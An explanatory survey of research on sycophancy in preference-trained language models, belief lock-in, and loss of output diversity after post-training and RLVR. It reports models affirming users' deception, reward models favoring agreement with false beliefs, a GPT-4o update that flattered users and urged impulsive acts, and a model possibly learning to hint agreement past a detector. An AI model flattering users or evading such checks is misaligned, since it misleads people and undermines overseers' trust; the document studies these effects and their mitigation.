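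Sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes such behavior more frequent.

### When training increases agreement

Suppose readers tell the cookery model that searing seals in the juices and ask how to cook a steak. The base model agrees with them in 40% of its answers and corrects them in 60%. One correction in five is tactful and the rest are blunt. Raters like tactful corrections best, then agreement, then blunt corrections.

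The table applies the exponential formula with β = 1. An answer's weight is exp(reward / β).

| Answer | Base share | Reward | Weight | Base share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 40% | 1 | 2.72 | 1.09 | 44% |
| Corrects bluntly | 48% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 20% |
| Corrects tactfully | 12% | 2 | 7.39 | 0.89 | 36% |

Agreement becomes more common because agreeing answers have a weight of 2.72, while corrections have an average weight of 2.28.

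To write this in general form, let p be the base share of agreeing answers, m₁ their average weight and m₀ the average weight of corrections. Agreeing answers then have a total weight of p·m₁ and corrections a total of (1 − p)·m₀, so

new share of agreement = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Subtracting p gives the change:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / average weight of all answers

In the example, that is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.44 / 2.45, or about 4 percentage points.

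Shapira and colleagues prove a general result for any behavior that can be scored. Training changes the behavior's average score by the covariance, across the base model's outputs, between that score and the weight exp(reward / β), divided by the average weight. The behavior therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight, even if raters don't reward it deliberately.

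The direction of the change can depend on β. With the same answers and rewards as before, agreement first rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger:

| β | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| before training | 40% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% |

Weak optimization moves the model toward the type of answer with the higher average reward, which here is agreement (1, versus 0.4 for correction). Strong optimization favors the highest-scoring individual answers, which here are tactful corrections. The pattern reverses if raters prefer corrections on average but give their highest scores to a few especially flattering answers. Weak optimization then reduces sycophancy, and strong optimization increases it.

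### Confident base models

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base model agrees half the time, and close to zero when it almost always gives the same kind of answer. Suppose β is 1 and every agreeing answer scores one unit more than every correction. A base model that agrees 40% of the time then rises to 64%, but one that agrees 1% of the time rises only to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification does not occur if the base model is confident in its own answer regardless of what the user believes.

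That conclusion depends on how strong the optimization is. With β at 0.1, the model that started at 1% ends up agreeing more than 99% of the time. Ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect if each round's penalty is measured against the latest model. In either case, a base model that agreed once in a million answers would reach about 2%. A model's initial confidence slows the change but may not prevent it over many rounds.

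### How a preference for agreement enters the reward

A reward model learns whether to favor agreement by training on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average the results. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the mean reward of agreement minus the mean reward of correction. In the steak example, raters choose agreement over a blunt correction 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) and over a tactful one 27% of the time (log-odds of −1). Four corrections in five are blunt, so the average is 0.6, which matches the difference between the mean rewards of agreement (1) and correction (0.4).

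Counting wins can give a different result from averaging rewards because log-odds give lopsided comparisons more weight. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than correction's.

Raters might favor agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. The model learns the raters' own beliefs only in the second case. In the first, raters who know that searing doesn't seal in the juices can still train a model to tell people that it does.

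Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when users rate the answers to their own questions, because the rater then shares the user's beliefs by definition. They haven't tested this, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button collects ratings in this way.

### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias using factual questions with added pressure from a user. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers told a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that gave the correct facts. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

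Correction had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreement had it on roughly 30% to 40%, where the reward would train a model to repeat its users' mistakes. The two sets of instructions may also have produced different writing styles, so part of the difference in reward could reflect a preference for an encouraging tone.

The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to answers from another model. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less often on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. These results support the prediction about direction, but none of the tests involved repeated rounds.

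### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts an amount λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = β × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀

In the steak example with β = 1, λ is about 0.18. Agreement stays at 40%, while tactful corrections rise from 12% to 39%. Among models that agree no more often than the base model does, this one is closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF.

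The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the base model already has. Developers also need to know which user beliefs are false and have a program that reliably detects agreement. A model trained against an unreliable detector might learn to hint at agreement in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their version, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

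### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

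OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The user trial had the same weakness as the training signal. If people prefer a model that agrees with them, asking more people whether they like it will not reveal the problem. In two experiments with 1,604 people in total, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again.

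OpenAI's account fits the covariance result, but it doesn't prove that the ratings caused the change. Several things changed at once, and neither statement gives results for a version of the update without the ratings. The episode also involved only one update, so it can't show what many rounds of training on user ratings would do.

### Agreeing with everyone

A sycophantic model can follow its evaluators' beliefs without settling on any one belief. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that tells one user the evidence for intermittent fasting is encouraging and tells another it looks weak.

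For this reason, *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) distinguishes variety across users from variety within a conversation. If 60% of users want to plan every meal and 40% prefer to improvise, a fully sycophantic model will recommend planning in 60% of its conversations. A survey of all its answers would find a healthy range of views, even though each user had met only their own. The paper also reports a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. On contested questions of value, both models tended to move toward the user's view and scored poorly on whether they changed position for good reasons.

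Sycophancy can therefore leave a model's overall diversity unchanged, or even raise it. It counts as narrowing only if the model can no longer disagree with someone who has already taken a side.

### When the evaluators learn from the model

All of this assumes that people's beliefs stay the same while the model changes. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that when people also learn from the model, the exchange between them can lock in false beliefs. They use "lock-in" for a state in which one belief becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade.

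Their mathematical model has N agents, which are one AI model and N − 1 people. Suppose they all want to know how long to boil an egg. In every round, each agent makes a new measurement, which is right on average but has some random error. The people don't talk to one another, but each tells the AI model their current estimate and how confident they are. The AI model combines these reports with its own measurements and tells everyone the result, which each person combines with their own measurements.

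Confidence here means precision, the inverse of a belief's variance, so it works like a count of measurements. It changes as follows:

AI model's confidence = its own evidence + λ₁ × sum of people's confidence

person's confidence = own evidence + λ₂ × AI model's confidence

The trust weight λ₁ measures how strongly the AI model learns from each person, and λ₂ measures how much each person trusts the AI model. A weight of 1 means using the other side's confidence without adjusting it. Estimates are averages weighted in the same way.

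The trouble comes from double counting. Suppose a cook who has boiled ten eggs reports her estimate, and the AI model includes it in the answer it gives her. She treats that answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on her own ten eggs. This makes her more confident, and when she reports that confidence, the same ten eggs are counted again.

One unit of the AI model's confidence adds λ₂ units to each of the N − 1 people. Each of them passes a fraction λ₁ of that back, so the amount that returns is

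(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this is less than 1, each echo is weaker than the one before, and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is more than 1, the echoes grow exponentially. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they can't outweigh the echoes, and the earliest evidence dominates permanently. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of converging on the truth. With 100 people, the threshold is reached when both trust weights are 0.1.

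### How wrong a locked-in belief would be

A probability of zero means the group never settles on exactly the right number, but it may come very close. Suppose each measurement has a standard deviation of one minute, there are 100 people, and both trust weights are 0.11, just above the threshold. By the model's equations, the locked-in estimate is typically less than two seconds off. Early measurements have the most influence, but they come from 101 agents whose errors mostly cancel out.

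Lock-in does more harm when people make the same early errors. Suppose a faulty batch of timers makes every measurement in the first ten rounds one minute too short, and all later measurements are right on average. Without the feedback loop, later data would eventually dilute the error to nothing. With the loop and the same trust weights as before, about 61% of the error, or 37 seconds, would remain permanently. A widespread misconception, such as the one about searing, is more like the faulty timers than like random error.

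The threshold is also harder to cross than the example suggests, because the example assumes that the AI model adds up people's confidence. If the AI model averaged it instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to be greater than 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI model more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

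### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with different opinions taken from a Reddit forum called Change My View. The same model played an authority that read and summarized everyone's opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their views according to an assigned level of trust.

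The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. A larger model scored each opinion from 0 to 1 between two extremes. On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they began in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5 and ended tightly clustered near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

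Convergence is not surprising when agents must keep consulting a trusted source and never receive new evidence. Their convergence near an extreme instead of in the middle is more interesting. The feedback loop may have caused this, but the leanings of GPT-4.1-Nano, which was used for every role, may also have caused it. GPT-4's prior had a similar effect when Zhu and Griffiths passed predictions about coins along a chain.

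### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. They removed conversations that looked automated, extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is higher when two randomly chosen concepts tend to be further apart in the tree, so that the smallest branch containing both is larger. They concentrated on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

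Over time, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups. They suggest that some of the increases may reflect people finding more uses for the models. In a separate analysis, diversity tended to fall with use among heavy users but rise among light users, possibly because light users who found the model unhelpful soon left.

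The researchers then checked whether the trend in value-related diversity changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, it turned downward at all three switches for which they had data. But the result for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo switch depended on the measure, and on one measure the trend seemed to turn upward.

They also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for factors such as language and date. After version switches, diversity was lower on all six measures, but the drop was statistically significant on only two. The drop on the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

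### Can the timing show cause?

The argument from timing is that if other influences on users change smoothly, an abrupt change on the day of a switch must come from the new version. This helps rule out slow trends, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, but it doesn't show which feature of the new version mattered. A new version may write differently, refuse different requests or be better at programming, and any of these could change what people ask about. A drop in diversity is evidence for lock-in only if it happened because the new version had learned from users' beliefs.

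The measure also tracks topics instead of opinions. Two people who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate mention many of the same concepts, and someone who stops asking about politics may not have changed their mind. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. They recommend randomized experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run. For example, a company could give some users a model retrained on recent conversations and give others a model updated in the same way but without those conversations.

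### Do people treat the model as independent evidence?

Lock-in depends on people failing to notice that a model is repeating their own beliefs to them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested something close to this with 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and received another example.

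When the examples were random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used OpenAI's unmodified GPT-5.1. The unmodified model also raised people's confidence about as much as a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. Participants found the rule 8.4% of the time when examples were chosen to fit their guess and 14.1% of the time when examples were chosen to contradict it. That difference was not statistically significant, so the contrast with random examples is the firmer result. This contrast suggests that people don't fully discount evidence that a model has fitted to their guess, at least within a conversation of about five minutes.

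Batista and Griffiths also prove that a sycophantic chatbot can polarize its users instead of locking them into one shared view. They assume that users treat the chatbot's examples as independent evidence, and that each user states a hypothesis with a probability equal to their current belief in it. Each user then becomes more certain over time, but the average belief across all users doesn't change. If everyone begins by giving a true claim a 60% chance, about 60% of them end up sure that it is true and 40% sure that it is false. This happens because each user hears their own view repeated, whereas in the lock-in model everyone hears the same combined view.

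Knowing that a chatbot might be sycophantic only partly protects users from false beliefs. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the unsuspecting users became at least 99% sure of a false claim within 100 exchanges. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how often it was, became this sure of a false claim much less often. They were still more vulnerable than users of an impartial chatbot when up to half of the replies were sycophantic. Above that level, the sycophancy became easier to detect and the risk fell.

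A chatbot limited to true statements could also mislead both kinds of user by choosing which facts to mention. So the lock-in model's assumption of complete double counting is too strong for wary users, but wariness doesn't remove the effect.

### Shared models, personal models and other people

Real assistants combine both patterns, since they share one set of learned habits but adapt to each user. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, a 2026 simulation of 100 writers, compares different balances of the two. The writers' styles converged faster and further when the shared model was retrained on their writing than when it assisted them without retraining. Diversity then leveled off instead of vanishing. It was about three times as high when the model adapted to each writer as when it adapted only to the whole group.

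Personalization can preserve variety across a population while leaving each person in a feedback loop with their own AI model. In the lock-in model, one person and one AI model are enough to lock in a belief if λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, which requires at least one of them to give the other's beliefs more weight than its own.

Contact with other people may weaken the loop, but the lock-in model leaves out such contact, and the simulation with 100 agents contained no people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues (2026) in which participants revised one another's stories. Groups of only AI models lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and models balanced creativity and diversity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues (2026) that opinions end up less polarized in mixed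 networks. Simulations that use language models in place of people may therefore overstate how quickly a real population would converge.

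## The Olmo 3 models: how much of the lost variety was error

Post-training tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an early demonstration by Kirk and colleagues (2023), who trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize text and found that RLHF made the summaries less varied in both wording and meaning. Such results are hard to interpret because a model's answers also become less varied when it stops making mistakes.

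In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tried to measure how much of the lost variety was error. They used Olmo 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. They compared 13 versions, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks and generated 16 answers to each prompt.

### Three training lines from one base model

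- The Think line reasons in writing before it answers. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then RLVR without a KL penalty.
- The Instruct line answers directly. It started from the Think model as it stood after SFT and went through SFT again, on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of RLVR followed.
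- The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO. Its six models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

The evaluator changed from stage to stage. In SFT, the developers chose outputs written by other models, while in RLVR a program scored the model's own outputs. SFT and DPO used fixed sets of examples, so only RLVR repeated the loop of generating outputs, selecting among them and training on the results.

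### Measuring diversity

The main measure, semantic diversity, is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of answers to the same prompt. To measure similarity, an embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Two answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1, and unrelated answers have one near 0.

The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many different answers a set contains:

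Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the answers, after dividing every entry by the number of answers. If the answers fall into groups, with identical answers inside each group and no similarity between groups, the λs are each group's share of the answers. Suppose a model explains how to cook rice 16 times, recommending simmering 12 times and boiling 4 times. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is about 1.75. The score would be 1 if all 16 answers were identical and 16 if they were all unrelated.

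However, two recipes for rice share a lot of vocabulary. If the embedding model gives them a similarity of 0.8, the score falls to 1.3, even though the language model recommends both methods as often as before. A score close to 1 therefore doesn't prove that only one idea is left.

Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety of wording, by counting distinct sequences of words, and logical variety, by having a classifier judge whether answers imply or contradict one another. Variety of wording and variety of meaning often moved in opposite directions. On short-story prompts, the Think line's score for wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 by the final model, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

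### Losses by stage

The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| RLVR | +4% | −5% |
| Kept at the end | 38% | 34% |

The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average.

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of methods but lost diversity at different stages, so the methods alone can't explain the pattern. Karouzos and colleagues also attribute it to the narrowness of the data. Two teachers with related training write similar solutions, and a model that imitates them learns to write that way too. The Think model then had little variety left for DPO to remove, while the Instruct model had more. Instruct also started from the already narrowed Think model, but SFT on broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

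This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The two sets of SFT data also differed in content and format, and the Instruct line had an extra stage of training. A cleaner test would train one model on solutions from two teachers and an otherwise identical model on solutions from ten. Both lines ended with about the same diversity, so broader data may only have delayed the loss.

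The RL-Zero models kept more variety partly because most of them changed less. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K's school math problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's about half the time, compared with 97% for the final Think and Instruct models' stories.

The researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to see whether the written reasoning was reducing the variety of their answers. They report that this didn't restore diversity on any task. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where the final Think model's semantic diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, winning 12.5% of comparisons with reference summaries instead of 38%, so most of the extra variety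 may have come from poor summaries.

### Separating errors from narrowing

Suppose a base model solves a math problem in half its attempts, using two different methods, and makes various mistakes in the other half. If training removes the mistakes and keeps both methods, overall diversity falls but diversity among correct answers doesn't. If training also removes one of the methods, diversity among correct answers falls too.

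Karouzos and colleagues used this idea on six tasks with checkable answers. They calculated semantic diversity once for all 16 answers and once for the correct ones only. The share of the loss that counts as narrowing is then

fall in diversity among correct answers / fall in diversity among all answers

On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, diversity among all answers fell by 0.202, from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the final Think model. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.132, from 0.196 to 0.064. Narrowing among correct answers therefore accounts for about 65% of the loss, but the paper's text gives 38%. The table compares the shares stated in the paper with those calculated from its results for the final Think and Instruct models.

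| Task | What counts as correct | Narrowing, as stated | Narrowing, from the final models' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | the answer obeys instructions about format | 83% | 91–95% |
| Three sets of math problems | the final answer is right | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP | the program passes its tests | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval | the program passes its tests | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct) |

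For the Instruct model, 38% of the lost variety on MBPP came from removing errors, so the text may have swapped the two shares. Either way, removing errors accounts for most of the lost variety on HumanEval and little of it on IFEval.

A model's outputs can also be diverse overall while its correct answers vary little. One RL-Zero model that was trained longer on code went from solving almost no HumanEval problems on the first try to solving 66.5%. Its overall diversity stayed slightly above the base model's, but its correct programs had a semantic diversity of only 0.071, compared with 0.091 for the Instruct model.

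### How far to trust the split

The HumanEval figure is based on very few correct answers from the base model. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved 14% of the 164 problems, or about 23. Measuring diversity among correct answers requires at least two per problem, so the base model's figure covers at most 23 problems, while the final models' figures cover nearly all 164. If those 23 problems were easy and had an obvious solution, the base model's correct programs would already be similar, and the split would understate narrowing. The paper also gives two success rates for the base model on this task, 1.6% per attempt in one table and 18% in another.

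MBPP allows a fairer comparison because the base model solved 54% of its problems within 16 attempts. The structural difference between correct programs, on a scale where 1 means they share nothing, fell from 0.93 to 0.59 in the Think line and 0.69 in the Instruct line. This supports the higher estimate of narrowing.

Another weakness is that Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which favors a model's most likely outputs. They checked the base model at its recommended temperature of 1 and found that 0.6 lowered its semantic diversity by only 11%. They didn't run this check on the trained models, which a low temperature can affect much more.

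The Olmo models might show a smaller loss of variety at a higher sampling temperature. Suppose a base model splits 60 to 40 between two one-word answers, and a trained model splits 85 to 15. At a temperature of 1, two sampled answers differ 48% of the time for the base model and 26% of the time for the trained model, so training has kept 53% of the variety. At a temperature of 0.6, they differ 45% and 10% of the time, so training seems to have kept only 22%.

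IFEval checks whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit, so a dull or confused answer can still be marked correct. Some of what the split counts as narrowing on IFEval could be bad writing that the checker didn't detect.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was not among the six tasks, but it provides more direct evidence of lost correct answers. The Think line's semantic diversity fell by 79%, while its first-try accuracy went from 10% to 9%. The share of questions answered correctly at least once in 16 tries fell from 28.5% for the base model to 19.3% for the Think line and 19.6% for the Instruct line. The Instruct line also became much more uniform without becoming more truthful.

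### Several views in one answer

Comparing whole answers misses any variety within them. Suppose a base model recommends salting a steak the night before in half its answers and just before cooking in the other half. After training, it explains in every answer that both work. Its answers are now nearly identical, but each one includes both views.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that something like this happened to Llama 2 7B. On 434 contested yes-or-no questions, the base model mostly gave one side, while the chat version mostly presented both and varied less between samples. The average answer also grew from 37 words to 412.

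To see what the chat version had lost, Lake and colleagues compared its answers to 50 open-ended questions with five base-model answers to each. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat answer covered. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. They conclude that alignment mainly removes low-quality material and gathers useful points into one longer answer.

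GPT-4 had been through post-training, so it may rate the kinds of content that post-training removes too low. An answer can also mention both sides and still favor one. The explanation fits questions about facts and opinions better than stories, because a model can't easily combine several plots in one story. On story prompts, Olmo's Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both lines.

The Olmo results on contested topics are consistent with some merging of views but don't establish it. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes questions about values, semantic diversity fell by 78% in both the Think and Instruct lines. By the logical measure, the final Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, while the Instruct model's agreed slightly more. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different views or incoherence. They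 also didn't record which views, if any, disappeared, so it's unclear whether the models lost reasonable ones.

### More good answers, but fewer kinds

Shypula and colleagues count only variety among acceptable outputs. They gave models 108 programming prompts that described the inputs but left the program's purpose open. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as different if they gave different results for the same inputs. For stories, a judge model rated quality and similarity.

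Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 10 run, and all 10 do different things. A trained model also writes 100, of which 80 run, but those 80 do only 40 different things. The trained model's working programs are more repetitive, but a user who samples 100 programs gets 40 different working programs from it and only 10 from the base model.

Models from the Llama family showed the same pattern. Preference training with DPO or RLHF reduced variety among acceptable programs, but it raised their number so much that the total variety of acceptable output increased. Preference-trained models also produced more variety in stories when the measure took quality into account.

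Which model is more useful can depend on how many outputs a user draws. In the example, the base model might produce 100 different working programs out of 1,000, while the trained model might keep repeating the same 40. The gain in quality probably matters more than the loss of variety to someone who asks only a few times, but someone searching for a rare solution may be better off with the base model. The standard for acceptable programs was also low, since a pointless program passes if it runs.

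### Sameness across companies

Models from different companies also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Across pairs of models, the average similarity between answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

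These scores can be high even when answers express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity between answers that took different approaches to the same prompt, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original answers passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models used a river. Neither study had a matching set of human answers, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

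*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) uses a simpler test that doesn't require similarity scores. In it, 105 models answered 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", with a single word, eight times each. When naming a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, although only 31% of the American students in an older survey named it first. When told simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses.

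Removing errors can't explain this uniformity, because other trees are good answers too. But the census measures default answers, so it doesn't show that the models can no longer name other trees. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different ones, though 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

### Where the shared answers come from

Parikh also tested Olmo checkpoints. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the share of answers that matched the most common answer across the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after SFT, then barely changed. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh compared the probabilities of about six popular answers in each category, the base model already ranked the most common one first in 68% of categories, and SFT didn't raise that figure. SFT seems to have made the model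 more consistently give the answers it already favored.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, using metaphors for time. Given a plain prompt, the Llama 3.1 8B base model compared time to many things. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's answer might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85% of the Olmo 3 base model's metaphors compared time to a thief. A base model's diversity therefore depends partly on the prompt, and so does the size of any later loss.

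The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama model on about a thousand examples, including one chosen metaphor for each of five topics. When the chosen metaphor used a comparison the model already favored, 48% to 92% of the model's later metaphors on that topic used the same comparison. When it was an odd food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it at all.

This complicates the explanation based on narrow data but is compatible with it. A base model's existing preferences may determine which answers are easiest to amplify, while the training data determine how much they are amplified. Parikh found that two DeepSeek models with the same base differed widely in how often they gave the usual answers, so later training matters.

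Similar answers from different companies' models are also weak evidence that any one evaluator's beliefs shaped them, because the companies may have trained on similar web pages or on one another's outputs. Still, the examples an evaluator chooses can teach a model something new. In the experiment by Fortier and colleagues, the model learned the odd metaphor for time once the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

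## Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) helps separate the effects of repeated training on approved outputs from those of an evaluator's mistakes. An editor can be wrong, and raters can prefer flattery to the truth. A program that compares a final answer with an answer key has neither weakness, apart from an occasional error in the key. If a model loses correct solutions with this evaluator, false beliefs can't be the reason.

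### One round, step by step

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, used a fairly typical setup. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and about 7,500 competition problems with known answers. Each of their 140 rounds had four steps:

1. The model attempts 1,024 of the problems, eight times each.
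2. A program finds the final answer in each attempt and compares it with the key.
3. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.
4. The updated model begins the next round.

Over the whole run, the model went through the problem set about 20 times. There was no KL penalty.

Many developers use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

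score = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If one of eight attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct attempt scores 2.65 and each wrong one scores −0.38. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

The program checks only the final answer. Different valid methods therefore earn the same reward, and so does faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

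### Estimating pass@k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers don't know p, so they draw N attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate what share of all possible sets of k attempts contains at least one of them:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from N. With 2 correct attempts out of 256, pass@1 is 0.8% and pass@128 is 75%. When k equals N, the estimate is 1 if any attempt is correct and 0 otherwise, so one lucky guess can change it from 0 to 1.

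Suppose a base model has a 0.5 probability of solving one problem and a 0.02 probability of solving another. After training, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0. The table shows the average over both problems.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 48% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The base model is already slightly ahead at four attempts, because the trained model never solves the second problem.

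### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models and started a long dispute. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

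Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school math problems in GSM8K that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

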